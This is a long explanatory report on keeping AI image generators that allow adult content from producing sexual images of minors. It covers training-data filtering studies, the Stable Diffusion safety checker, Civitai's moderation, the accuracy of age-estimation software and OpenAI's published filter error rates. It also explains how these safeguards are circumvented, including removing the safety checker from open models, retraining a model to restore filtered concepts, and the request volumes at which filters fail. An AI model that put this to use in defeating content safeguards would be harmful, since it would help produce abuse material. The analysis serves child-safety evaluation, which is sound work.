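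Perfect detection is also hard to define for scraped photographs of people who look about 18, because a filter has to judge by apparent age, as a check on finished pictures does. A developer could remove everyone who looks under 25 to be safe, but this would also remove many pictures of young adults. That loss may be acceptable in training data, because customers don't notice missing training pictures, but the model would probably become worse at drawing people in their early twenties.

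### Mothers, women and playgrounds

Pictures of children often include parents, toys and playgrounds, so a filter that removes children also removes many pictures of those. To measure this effect, the researchers gave the models the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman" 50 times each.

The filtered model trained on pictures with faces had much more trouble drawing playgrounds. The researchers think this is because most people photographed at playgrounds are children, so the filter removed most of that dataset's playgrounds. The main filter had no significant effect of this kind on the other dataset, where more than half of the pictures contain no people.

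After filtering, the women in the "mother" pictures looked about nine years older with one dataset and more than 12 years older with the other. Koltermann adds that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The women in the "woman" pictures did not look significantly older with either dataset, though the pictures from the face dataset looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

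For the prompt "woman", the researchers found no reliable shift toward older-looking adults in models trained on few children. Such a shift could have helped an explicit mode by producing fewer youthful-looking figures when a prompt doesn't mention age. However, the researchers were looking for side effects, and 50 ordinary pictures per model are not enough to estimate how often an explicit mode would produce someone who looks under 18.

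The researchers also tried a filter with fewer false alarms. It removed some of the side effects on the face dataset, but on the other dataset it led to fewer playgrounds in the generated images and made the mothers look more like paintings. A standard score for overall image quality barely changed in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it might not notice these problems.

Thorn had warned that excessive cleaning could make a model worse at harmless tasks. This would be a serious loss for a general-purpose generator, since customers have good reasons to want pictures of children, such as for a storybook or a birthday card. A company could avoid the loss by training a second model without children and using it only for the explicit mode. That would satisfy the recommendation, which concerns the training data of each individual model. But the company would have to pay for a second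 model, and today's detection methods would still leave many children in its training data.

### How far the results apply

The models in the study were much smaller than commercial ones and produced pictures only 256 pixels wide. They used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, which the researchers chose partly because offenders often use it. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to affect newer designs similarly, since it changes the data and not the design, but they did not test any.

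The researchers expect filtering to protect less on larger datasets. The same detection rate leaves more pictures of children in a larger dataset, and models trained on more data are better at combining concepts. If they are right, 12 requests is a high estimate of the effort needed.

The choice of glasses could have the opposite effect. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and some of the pictures that got past the filter probably showed children wearing them. The study didn't test bodies or poses, and a filtered model might be worse at combining concepts when more of the picture has to change. The researchers accept that CSAM is more complex than their substitute, but they can't legally test how much this matters.

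These two sources of error may not cancel out, so 12 is not a reliable figure for a commercial product. The finding about open-weight models is better supported. It depends on whether further training can put back what a filter removed, and the researchers saw this happen with both children and Sprigatito.

Thorn suggests testing a model indirectly, within the law, by checking separately whether it can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children. A model that does both well and is good at combining concepts may also be able to produce CSAM. A model built for an explicit mode is designed to produce adult sexual content, so its result would depend mostly on how well the company had removed children from its training data.

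The raters in the study did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child, so Creţu and colleagues conclude that completely preventing CSAM may not be a workable goal. They propose that developers aim instead to make a model useless to offenders. That is a sensible way to judge a defence against deliberate misuse, but a company with an explicit mode also has to prevent its model from producing such material when nobody asked for it.

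### Filtering as one layer among several

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a company that runs a closed model would normally also check prompts and generated images. Thorn's document recommends combining filtering with these checks, testing before release, and ways for users to report problems. A weak safeguard can be worth having in such a system because its effect multiplies with the effects of the others.

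Suppose that 80% of requests for a forbidden picture succeed with an unfiltered model and 20% with a filtered one, and that a check on the finished picture misses 1% of forbidden pictures. Without filtering, 0.8% of requests get through, and a user needs 373 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success. With filtering, 0.2% get through, and the user needs 1,497. The company has about four times as many requests in which to notice what the user is doing and close the account.

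This calculation assumes that the check catches pictures from both models equally well, which the shift in age makes doubtful. If the check misses 1% of pictures of seven-year-olds but 4% of pictures of 15-year-olds, then 0.8% of requests to the filtered model also produce a picture that gets past the check, and filtering brings no benefit. To find out whether filtering helps, a company would have to test the filtered model and the check together, using the kinds of figure that the filtered model draws. Creţu and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

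Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they use or how well these work. She wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic misuse and publish the results, including the side effects.

Kale and colleagues describe two lines of research that might help with open-weight models, which can't rely on later checks. One is to design models that can't combine certain concepts even if they have learned both. The other is to make models resist harmful further training, for example by losing their abilities when someone attempts it. Both are at an early stage, and existing methods of the second kind often require training on the material the model is supposed to resist, which most researchers can't legally access.

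## Open models and Civitai: adult content allowed, childlike figures banned

The developers of Stable Diffusion released the model in 2022 with a safety checker, a small separate program that checks finished pictures and replaces blocked ones with a black image. It included a rule about children, but the rule was of little use to anyone who wanted to allow nudity.

### The safety checker

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers stored the lists for 17 concepts, mostly sexual, and gave each its own threshold. For every finished picture, the checker calculates 17 scores:

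sᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − τᵢ + δ

Here v is the picture's list, cᵢ is the stored list for concept i, cos(v, cᵢ) measures how similar the two are, and τᵢ is the threshold. The adjustment δ is normally zero. Any score above zero blocks the picture, as in the code of Bumblebee, a software library with its own version of the checker.

Before this step, the checker compares the picture with a shorter list of "special care" concepts, which researchers generally take to describe young children. A match raises δ to 0.01, which in effect lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The checker therefore blocks a picture that resembles a child at a slightly lower level of similarity to a sexual concept.

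Boykis (2022), a machine-learning engineer, went through the code and found the 17 concepts only as numbers, with nothing to show what they stood for. According to a model card on Hugging Face, the developers hid them on purpose to make reverse engineering less likely. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* recommends the program for identifying images that are not safe for work, but lists its developer as "More information needed". Outsiders could not simply look up which ages the special-care concepts covered, or whether they worked on drawings.

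The special-care concepts could only make the nudity check stricter, not block a picture by themselves. The checker was meant to block nude adults too, so someone who wanted pictures of them had to do without the whole checker and lost the special-care concepts, the only part that took account of age.

Users who run the model themselves can leave the checker out because it isn't part of the model's parameters. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Stable Diffusion* (2024) similarly says that later safeguards have limited effect once a model is freely available.

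The developers also filtered the training data for later releases. This had limited success with Stable Diffusion 2, and users could keep using an older model. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* defends open release by arguing that researchers and authorities can inspect open models.

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, in effect since 31 July 2025, prohibits using its models for sexually explicit content or suggestive depictions of minors. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its image generator the day before the policy took effect. A licence can change what a company offers publicly, but it is much harder to enforce against an anonymous user who has a copy of the model.

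### What Civitai allows

Civitai, a company in Boise, Idaho, opened its site in late 2022. People use it to share image models they have altered, and visitors can download these models or generate pictures on the site. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) estimated that the site offered tens of thousands of models by August 2023. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), it had about 3 million registered users in November 2024.

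*Civiverse* (2024), which collected data on 6.5 million Civitai images, describes content ratings from PG to XXX, loosely modelled on American film ratings. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a rise in the share of images labelled not safe for work, from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Some of these images may not be sexual, because the top rating also covers disturbing graphic content.

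Civitai permits sexual pictures of fictional adults. According to Portnoff and Simpson, its terms forbid CSAM and other sexually exploitative depictions of children. The terms also forbid users to upload or use models for photorealistic depictions of minors, whether or not they are sexual.

Civitai's ban on photorealistic minors excludes children from realistic images entirely, as Creţu and colleagues recommend doing with either children or sexual content in training data. A moderator who sees a photorealistic child can take the picture down without deciding whether it is sexual. For drawings, Civitai tries to separate innocent pictures of children from exploitative ones, so the moderator has to judge both the figure's age and the content.

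JanitorAI, a site for chatbot characters that also allows adult content, is stricter on this point. Its *Content Guidelines* ban every character under 18, including those in wholesome stories.

### How Civitai reviews pictures

Civitai runs several checks on pictures that users make with its own generator. Software searches the prompt for forbidden words, and a classifier assesses it together with the user's earlier prompts. A user who seems to be asking for abuse images gets a warning, and repeated attempts lead to suspension. Other classifiers check the finished picture for signs of minors and sexual content. Human reviewers examine whatever the software flags, and Civitai reports confirmed abuse images to NCMEC.

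Civitai also modifies the models on its generator with add-ons called "semi-permeable membranes", which suppress particular concepts or combinations of concepts. Portnoff and Simpson report that the generator's models did not accept uploaded pictures, so users could not misuse a real child's photograph by uploading it there.

Users can also train their own add-ons on the site. If a training set shows any minors, reviewers check whether it also contains adult sexual content. This check applies Thorn's advice about training data on a small scale. Civitai found 74 instances of CSAM in these sets.

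Civitai says its in-house image classifiers are 75% to 80% accurate, the same range it gave a year earlier. Accuracy is the share of all images that a classifier gets right, so it doesn't measure recall or precision. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of forbidden images and 80% of permitted ones, and 1,000 images in a million are forbidden. It would catch 800 forbidden images, miss 200, and wrongly flag 199,800 permitted ones. Only about one flagged image in 250 would be forbidden, and reviewers would have to find those among more than 200,000, many of them difficult to judge.

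Between joining Thorn's initiative in April 2024 and the latest report, Civitai detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on sexualising children. Over the same period, it confirmed that 191 of the images its generator produced were abuse images. The second number may be so much lower because the prompt checks stopped nearly everything, or because the image checks missed a good deal. To find out, someone would have to review a random sample of the images that Civitai delivered.

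### Failures and promises

In December 2023, 404 Media published an investigation based on internal documents from OctoML, which supplied computing power for Civitai's image generator. OctoML's staff had worried that some of the images could count as child pornography. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai introduced a mandatory add-on the day the investigation appeared. When software found a mature theme or keyword in a prompt, the add-on altered the model's output to prevent sexual images of minors. OctoML also added a filter.

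The add-on worked while the model was generating the image, so it could in principle prevent youthful-appearing outputs that the user had not asked for. But it depended on software recognising the prompt as mature. Portnoff (2024) found in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that in mid-2024 Civitai still had no automated filter or comprehensive human review for its generator's finished pictures. The site therefore allowed nudity without a systematic way to catch youthful-appearing outputs. In March 2025, according to Civitai's own account in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), it began scanning generated pictures with a model that can interpret images.

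These checks don't apply to models that people download. Portnoff noted that Civitai used its concept-suppressing add-ons only on its own generator and still offered unprotected copies of models that researchers had confirmed could produce CSAM. By the 2025 report, Civitai had removed 282 models after finding that they could produce abusive or exploitative images of children, and had restored 15 with safeguards. It relied heavily on user reports to find such models, and people may have downloaded a model many times before anyone reported it.

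Thorn wanted Civitai to test each model before hosting it. In 2024 Civitai said it lacked the hardware and hoped to have a trial system "later this year". In their October 2025 report, Portnoff and Simpson record much the same answer, again with a trial system expected later in the year. Civitai had also not yet started comparing images with outside lists of known CSAM, and was still seeking a licence for Microsoft's matching software.

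In its defence, Civitai told Thorn that about a quarter of its development time had gone into moderation tools. *From Regex to Real-Time*, published in November 2025, lists a partnership with Thorn to detect CSAM in generated and uploaded content. Civitai argues there that because every system makes mistakes, "speed of iteration matters more than initial accuracy." New rules that once took days or weeks of engineering now take hours.

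That argument is reasonable for a public gallery, where moderators can remove a picture and adjust the software that missed it. It is much weaker for downloadable models, because Civitai cannot correct a copy on someone else's computer. This is why Portnoff asked for models to be tested before they are hosted.

Critics also doubt how well Civitai enforces new rules. The site banned depictions of real people in May 2025. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that users could still find deepfake requests and the responses to them there.

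### Pressure from payment companies

Payment companies got faster results from Civitai than child-safety organisations did. In April 2025 the site had to ban several more categories of content to satisfy the payment companies, and it did so within hours. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists incest, self-harm and certain fetishes among the banned themes.

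Civitai lost card payments despite these concessions. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai's processor would stop handling them on 23 May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai announced its ban on real people's likenesses the same month and attributed it partly to new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai told users that it had to comply to remain accessible to the wider public and keep paying creators.

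Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic models and posts under the same kind of pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment companies as having the final say over what people can easily publish online.

Civitai eventually separated its adult business from the rest. In October 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a version without adult content that took card payments through Stripe. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that in April 2026 all mature content moved from the main site, civitai.com, to a second site, civitai.red. According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's advertisement, civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

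If that is right, card companies have lost much of their direct influence over the adult site, where the age rule matters most. They can still refuse to serve civitai.com, but the adult site no longer takes card payments. The restrictions 404 Media reported also dealt with themes and real people, which moderators can often identify without judging how old a fictional figure looks.

### Age in drawn figures

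Civitai told Thorn that it had struggled to write consistent guidelines for stylised depictions of children, especially in anime. Moderators pass disputed cases to senior colleagues, who try to keep decisions consistent. The team then refines its criteria in review sessions.

Viewers judge age in photographs partly from proportions. Children have large eyes for their faces, small noses and jaws, smooth skin, and large heads for their bodies. Anime artists often give adults several of these features too. A 30-year-old office worker may have enormous eyes, a tiny nose, a slight build and no lines on her face, and readers know she is an adult because the story shows her going to work.

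A feature helps a viewer judge age only if it is more common at some ages than at others. Suppose that one figure in ten is a child, and that in photographs 80% of children and 5% of adults have eyes above a certain size relative to the face. A figure with such eyes then has a 64% chance of being a child. Now suppose that in a drawn style 95% of children and 90% of adults have them. The chance is then 10.5%, barely above the original 10%. Smooth skin and a small nose also help little if the artist draws everyone that way.

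A classifier that learned age from photographs is therefore likely to rate many drawn adults as childlike. A threshold strict enough to catch most childlike figures would then also block much of the style. A company could train a new classifier on drawings, but the people labelling them would face the same ambiguous faces and bodies.

Image generators learn these conventions from their training images. A user who asks for an adult in an anime style may get a figure with a childlike face because the style usually depicts adults that way.

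Moderators can look for other clues, such as clothing or a classroom in the background, but many pictures have no setting that helps. A caption may give the figure's age as 25, but anyone can write that under any picture. Some fictional characters are supposedly hundreds of years old but look about ten. A character from a known series may have an official age, but an artist can draw them older or younger.

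In some of these cases, JanitorAI doesn't accept a stated age as sufficient. If a character is under 18 in the original work, users may depict an older version only if the description reflects a genuinely adult life and the picture shows a convincingly mature adult. Moderators can then look for signs of adulthood and reject any figure whose age is ambiguous. This is safer than approving every figure who isn't obviously a child, but on a site full of anime pictures it would also exclude many characters whom their creators and most readers regard as adults.

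Whether a figure looks under 18 also depends on who is judging. Civitai has a game in which users rate how explicit pictures are, and it says their millions of monthly ratings provide "ground truth data" for improving its system. In the 2026 version, described in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes*, players earn points for each correct vote and can exchange them for the site's currency. If a site used such ratings to decide apparent age, regular viewers of anime might see adults where a police officer or a payment company would see children. Some countries' laws also cover drawings, so the users' judgment may not be final.

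Civitai separately bans photorealistic images of figures who look under 18, even innocent ones, so moderators must also judge whether an image is photorealistic. They may disagree when an image generator combines anime proportions with realistic skin and lighting. If they decide that an image of a figure who looks under 18 isn't photorealistic, they still have to decide whether it is exploitative.

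## How well people and software judge whether someone looks under 18

People find age hard to judge even in ordinary photographs. Criminal courts faced this problem long before image generators existed. Prosecutors often had a sexual picture but couldn't identify the person in it, so they asked doctors how old the person looked.

### Doctors as judges of age

Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, tested how well experts could judge from pictures whether people who had gone through puberty were under 18, and found that they did badly. According to *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which appears to describe the same experiment, forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists were no better at this than lay people. Cattaneo and colleagues concluded that nobody has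 an objective method for this age group, and urged courts to be extremely cautious.

Many expert opinions relied on the Tanner stages, a five-step scale of puberty named after the British paediatrician James Tanner. In 1998 Tanner and Arlan Rosenbloom, an American paediatric endocrinologist, warned against using the stages to estimate age. The scale describes how far a child has developed, and children develop at very different ages. In the US figures in *Development of Tanner Stage–Age Adjusted CDC Height Curves*, the median age of white girls at the last stage was 16.1, and the youngest was 11.2. Adults normally stay at that stage, so it can't distinguish a girl of 15 from a woman of 30. The fourth stage doesn't prove that someone is a child either, because some women never develop beyond it.

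Reuters Health reported that Rosenbloom and his colleagues later examined 547 published pictures of adult women and concluded that judging age from sexual characteristics may not be reliable enough for prosecutions. In Rosenbloom's view, courts often convicted people of "felonious bad taste" over pictures that were unpleasant but legal. Yet *Towards a method for determining age ranges from faces of juveniles* says most experts still rely on sexual characteristics, despite repeated warnings.

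Faces are more useful. In a pilot study, *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*, Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues found that experts who judged young people's ages from their faces were wrong by 1.63 years on average. The researchers considered such estimates reasonably accurate up to the age of 18. This contradicts the earlier experiment less than it seems to, because someone with an average error of 1.63 years can tell a nine-year-old from a 15-year-old but will often confuse 17 with 19.

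Professionals who classify abuse images have trouble with the same cases. A study of how analysts identify and classify this material drew on interviews with four of them, partly about 36 images on which coders had disagreed. The difficulty came mostly from the child's stage of development or an ambiguous context.

### Software that estimates age from a face

Many companies now use software to estimate people's ages, mostly to keep children away from products such as alcohol or adult websites. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first tested such programs in 2014 and now tests new ones continuously as developers submit them. NIST runs the programs on millions of official photographs of people whose ages are known.

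In 2014 the best program was wrong by 4.3 years on average. By November 2026 the best program's average error on about 6.2 million visa photographs was 2.3 years, and 71% of its estimates were within three years of the person's age, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*. For 13- to 17-year-olds, the best program had an average error of 1.45 years, slightly better than Ratnayake's experts, though the experts judged different faces.

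An average error doesn't show whether a program's estimates are too high or too low. Estimating a 17-year-old's age as 14 or as 20 is a three-year error either way, but only the estimate of 20 lets the teenager pass as an adult. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST's results from August 2026, found that programs tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. Two of the most accurate programs markedly overestimated teenagers' ages.

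Programs trained to answer yes or no to the question "is this person over 18?" did no better than programs that estimate an age, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's main report on the tests.

### Why shops ask 24-year-olds for identification

The legal age for buying alcohol in the United Kingdom is 18, but many shops follow a policy called Challenge 25, under which cashiers ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The margin is there because a cashier who checked only customers who looked under 18 would sell alcohol to a lot of 16- and 17-year-olds.

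A simple model shows how much a margin helps. Suppose that software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years. About 68% of estimates are then within three years of the truth, a little worse than the best program in November 2026. The share of people of age a who pass a cut-off of c is

1 − Φ((c − a) / 3)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 16-year-old and a cut-off of 21, (21 − 16) / 3 is about 1.67, and 4.8% of the curve lies above that point.

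| Cut-off | 16-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 21 | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 84.1% |

With a cut-off of 18, a quarter of 16-year-olds pass. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops nearly all of them but also stops five out of six 22-year-olds.

At a cut-off of 25, software does worse in tests than the model predicts. The August 2025 update of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues gives results for photographs of immigration applicants taken in offices, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. A program from Regula, one of the best in that update, passed 1.2% of 16-year-olds, about nine times the share in the model. One reason is that programs tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. If every estimate in the model were two years too high, 1% of 16-year-olds would pass. Very large errors may also be more common than a bell curve predicts.

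The results also show that the share of people a program passes rises steadily with age, with no jump at the legal cutoff of 18. Regula's program passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds, 4.0% of 18-year-olds and 12.0% of 20-year-olds. The median program of the 33 in the update passed 7.8% of 17-year-olds and 10.7% of 18-year-olds, and the worst passed more than half of the 17-year-olds.

Some newer programs do much better. In NIST's November 2026 results, the best one passed only 0.2% of boys and 0.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 on border photographs. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because they combine all four ages, and 14-year-olds are far easier to recognise as minors than 17-year-olds. Biometric Update found that only one of 61 programs kept the share of wrongly accepted people below 1% for both sexes and every type of photograph, both at a legal age of 18 with a cut-off of 25 and at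 a legal age of 21 with a cut-off of 28.

A shop can misjudge the age of so many young adults without much harm because the cashier only asks for identification. A 22-year-old who looks 19 shows a driving licence and buys the wine. A generated figure has no licence, so the software's estimate is usually final. A company could send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer, but the reviewer could also judge only by the figure's appearance.

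### Whose age the software gets wrong

Software wrongly accepts girls as old enough more often than boys of the same age. In September 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* compared results by program, type of photograph and cut-off, and found that the share wrongly accepted was higher for females in about 86% of the comparisons.

Region of birth makes a large difference too. With one program from the company Innovatrics, 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa passed a cut-off of 25, compared with about 2% of boys from the same region and 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe. Three of the four programs that NIST added in September 2026 overestimated the ages of 14- to 17-year-old girls from West Africa more than those of any other group. One of them overestimated these girls' ages by about six years on average, so it would typically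 judge a 16-year-old among them to be 22. That error removes much of the safety margin that a cut-off of 25 provides.

NIST doesn't measure the effect of skin tone directly. Hanaoka and colleagues consider skin tone technically difficult to recover from a photograph, and they expect software to respond to many other facial features, such as the shape of the jaw. They use region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Their results can therefore show that a program performs differently across groups, but not whether skin tone is the reason.

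Software estimates age less accurately from poor photographs. At the border, an officer takes photographs with a webcam, often in bad light and with the traveller's head turned. The office photographs have a plain background and the person faces the camera. For people aged 18 to 24, a program from the company Yoti had an average error of 3.3 years with office photographs and 4.3 years with border photographs. Eyeglasses also increased the error of four of the first six programs that NIST tested in its current evaluation. Yoti's chief executive argues that independent tests should use sharp selfies because his customers' software normally receives those. Generated pictures are usually sharp too, but those made in an explicit mode can show a person in dim light with her face half turned away, which is closer to the border photographs.

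### A figure with no true age

Generated faces have no birth dates, so researchers who test age-estimation software on them need something else to compare its estimates with. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) used the age in the prompt. They wrote 12,960 prompts for ordinary portraits of people aged 10 to 78, covering 212 nationalities, and ran them through three image generators. Two programs then estimated the age of each face.

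The average gap between the requested age and the program's estimate was 3.0 to 5.3 years, depending on the generator and the program. Nobody can say how much of that gap comes from the generator and how much from the program. If a prompt asks for a 20-year-old and the program estimates 16, the program may have misjudged a face that most people would place at 20, or the generator may have drawn a teenager. A company would want to block the picture only in the second case. The programs' estimates also differed from each other. On faces from the generator Flux, the average gap was 5.3 years with one program and 4.7 with the other.

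Flux followed the requested age across the whole range from childhood to old age, but much less closely within a single decade. For people in their twenties, the correlation between requested and estimated age was only 0.38, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. If a company tries to create a safety margin by quietly changing a request for a 20-year-old to one for a 25-year-old, a generator like this may produce a face that looks much the same.

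One of the two programs judged 2% to 3% of the faces from two generators to be more than 11 years younger than the prompt had specified. Many of these faces were probably of older people, since large errors were most common for them, so one can't conclude that 2% of requests for a 28-year-old produce someone who looks 16. Novikov and colleagues found that the faces with these extreme errors typically had stylised or ambiguous features.

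NIST's findings about particular groups don't always hold for generated images either. In photographs, leading programs tend to overestimate the ages of people from East Africa. But when one of the generators in Novikov's study drew people with African nationalities, the software estimated their ages at almost two years below the requested age on average. A company that corrected its estimates based on tests on photographs could therefore make them worse for generated figures.

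A generated figure has only an apparent age, so it matters how much viewers disagree about it. Suppose their estimates for one figure average 20, again with a standard deviation of three years. A quarter of them will think she is under 18. If the company wants no more than one viewer in 20 to take a figure for a minor, the average estimate has to be about 23, and for one in 100 it has to be about 25. Shops use 25 for a different reason, but a similar margin makes sense here even if the company's software could predict the average estimate perfectly.

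In a generated image, the face and body can also suggest different ages, because the generator learns from many different people and may put a 15-year-old's face on an adult body. NIST's tests cover only faces. The body can't show whether someone is under 18 either, because doctors can't tell a mature teenager from an adult by physical development.

A company could estimate age from the face and the body separately and accept a picture only if both estimates pass. In the earlier model, with a cut-off of 21 for each, 0.2% of 16-year-olds would pass, compared with 4.8% with one estimate, but 60% of 22-year-olds would fail, compared with 37%. These numbers assume the two estimates go wrong independently. Soft lighting or a style that smooths skin could make both the face and the body look younger or older, and then the second check would reject fewer of the pictures that passed the first.

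Some companies already detect abuse images by combining a nudity classifier with an age estimator, partly because they can't legally collect abuse images to train on. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out that this method can miss a picture that doesn't show the child's face. They also complain that vendors of child-safety software publish hardly any standard information about its errors, so customers typically can't find out how well it works on generated images or on people of different sexes and skin tones. OpenAI has published some error rates for its own filters, but smaller companies that buy filtering software largely have to guess where to set the cut-off.

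### Young by default

How often a company has to make these difficult judgements depends on what its generator draws when the user doesn't mention age. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* examined 56,000 portraits from eight models, made with prompts that mentioned no age, though most mentioned an emotion. All eight models produced a larger share of young faces than there are young people in the world's population. In six of them, more than 80% of the faces were in the 20–39 age group.

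The software placed most of these people above 18, but the study can't show how many of the young adults would pass for 17. The software's age groups are broad, with a boundary at 20, so a face that looks 21 and one that looks 38 count the same. Across three test collections, it put 73% of real people into the right age group, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring groups.

There is some evidence that generators make women look younger than men. In Novikov's study, one of the programs estimated men from Flux to be 2.2 years older than requested on average, and women 0.7 years older. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it estimated men to be 0.3 years younger than requested and women 1.1 years younger. So women looked 0.8 to 1.5 years younger than men for the same requested age. The software may explain part of this gap, since Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that it judges men more accurately.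 In the other study, prompts for sad, angry or frightened people produced more men, and sadness and fear also made the faces look more middle-aged.

In the model with a standard deviation of three years, lowering a figure's average apparent age from 20 to 19 raises the share of viewers who take it for a minor from 25% to 37%.

Both studies used ordinary portraits, so they are only indirect evidence about an explicit mode. Requests for nude pictures could make the people generated look older or younger, depending on the model's training pictures and what its users ask for. The face detector in the larger study also discarded cartoons, so the study's results don't apply to drawn figures.

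### Adults who look young

With a wide margin, a service treats many adults as if they might be children. Some women of 25 look 17, and some adults are very short or slight. Refusing every figure who resembles them implies that their bodies are unfit to appear in sexual pictures. The burden also falls unevenly. Biometric Update found that, at a cut-off of 25, programs in NIST's tests accepted on average about 51% of 24-year-old women from Eastern Europe and 70% of 24-year-old men from East Africa.

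The usual defence of Challenge 25, that being asked for identification is a small nuisance, doesn't apply to an image filter, because a generated figure can't show any. But a wrong refusal does little harm. The adult customer can still use the service and loses only one picture of someone who doesn't exist, and the service can offer another in which the figure looks 30. A filter that is too lenient may deliver a sexual picture of someone who looks like a child. That mistake is worse, so a company can justify refusing a great many harmless pictures to prevent it once.

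That reply is less convincing for adults who want pictures of people like themselves. A woman of 30 who is 140 centimetres tall may find that the service refuses to generate figures with her build or makes them look older. A company can reduce this harm by not counting height or a slight build as evidence of youth when the face is clearly adult. Software that looks only at faces already does this, but it doesn't work when the face is hidden. There is no similar remedy for women whose faces look young, because the face is the best evidence available.

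A company could also try to spread the errors more fairly across groups by setting different cut-offs, such as a higher one for women whose ages its software tends to overestimate. It would then have to sort figures by sex and ethnicity before judging their age, but generated figures have no true ethnicity, just as they have no true age.

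## OpenAI's image filters and their published error rates

OpenAI has published more than other developers about how often its image filters fail. Most of the figures are in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. All the image and video generators in these cards block sexual content, so a sexual picture of a minor has to get past both a nudity check and an age check. One can still use the figures to estimate what happens when a company allows nudity and has to rely on the age check.

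Most companies publish much less than OpenAI. Runway, which makes video generators, describes similar checks in *Our Approach to Child Safety* and mentions 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, but that number doesn't show how much the checks missed.

### From the request to the finished picture

ChatGPT's chat model reads each request before it reaches 4o image generation, the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, and can refuse to start the generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of these refusals, based on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. With only the later checks switched on, the system produced a forbidden picture in 4.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's refusals lowered this to 2.9% but raised the share of permitted requests that the system turned down from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts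 meant to resemble everyday use, the refusals had little effect on either rate.

If the chat model goes ahead, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture before the generator draws anything. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later generator, reports a test of the prompt check. OpenAI let the generator answer 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. A grading program judged 685 of the results to be forbidden, and the prompt check would have stopped 529 of those, or 77%.

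In the generator's "thinking mode", which works out a picture in more detail before drawing it, the prompt check caught only 48% of the forbidden pictures. OpenAI trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and it produced far fewer forbidden ones. Perhaps it did this with the blatant requests, leaving the prompt check with the less obvious ones.

Uploaded pictures go through more checks because they may show real children. OpenAI uses Thorn's software to compare them with known abuse images. If a match is confirmed, OpenAI rejects the picture, reports it to NCMEC and bans the account. It also uses a Thorn classifier to check both uploads and generated pictures for abuse images that aren't already known. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it refused to edit any realistic picture of a child, so it needed another classifier to recognise children in uploads. OpenAI's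 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an added check that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together, since each may look harmless on its own.

Once the picture is finished, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its content rules checks it and can block it before the user sees it. In the Images 2.0 test, this model caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures, or 87%. The prompt check caught another 60, so 27 pictures, or 3.9%, would have got past both. For videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the output checks covered two frames per second and blocked the whole video if they classified it as unsafe.

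These rates depend on the grading program that classified pictures as forbidden or allowed. OpenAI ran it ten times on each picture and used the consensus, which removes random errors but not ones the program makes every time. If the grading program and the reasoning model both classified a youthful-looking figure as an adult, the picture would not be among the 685, so the test would not count it as a miss. This is a bigger concern for apparent age than for something like a bloody wound, because judgments of age leave more room for disagreement.

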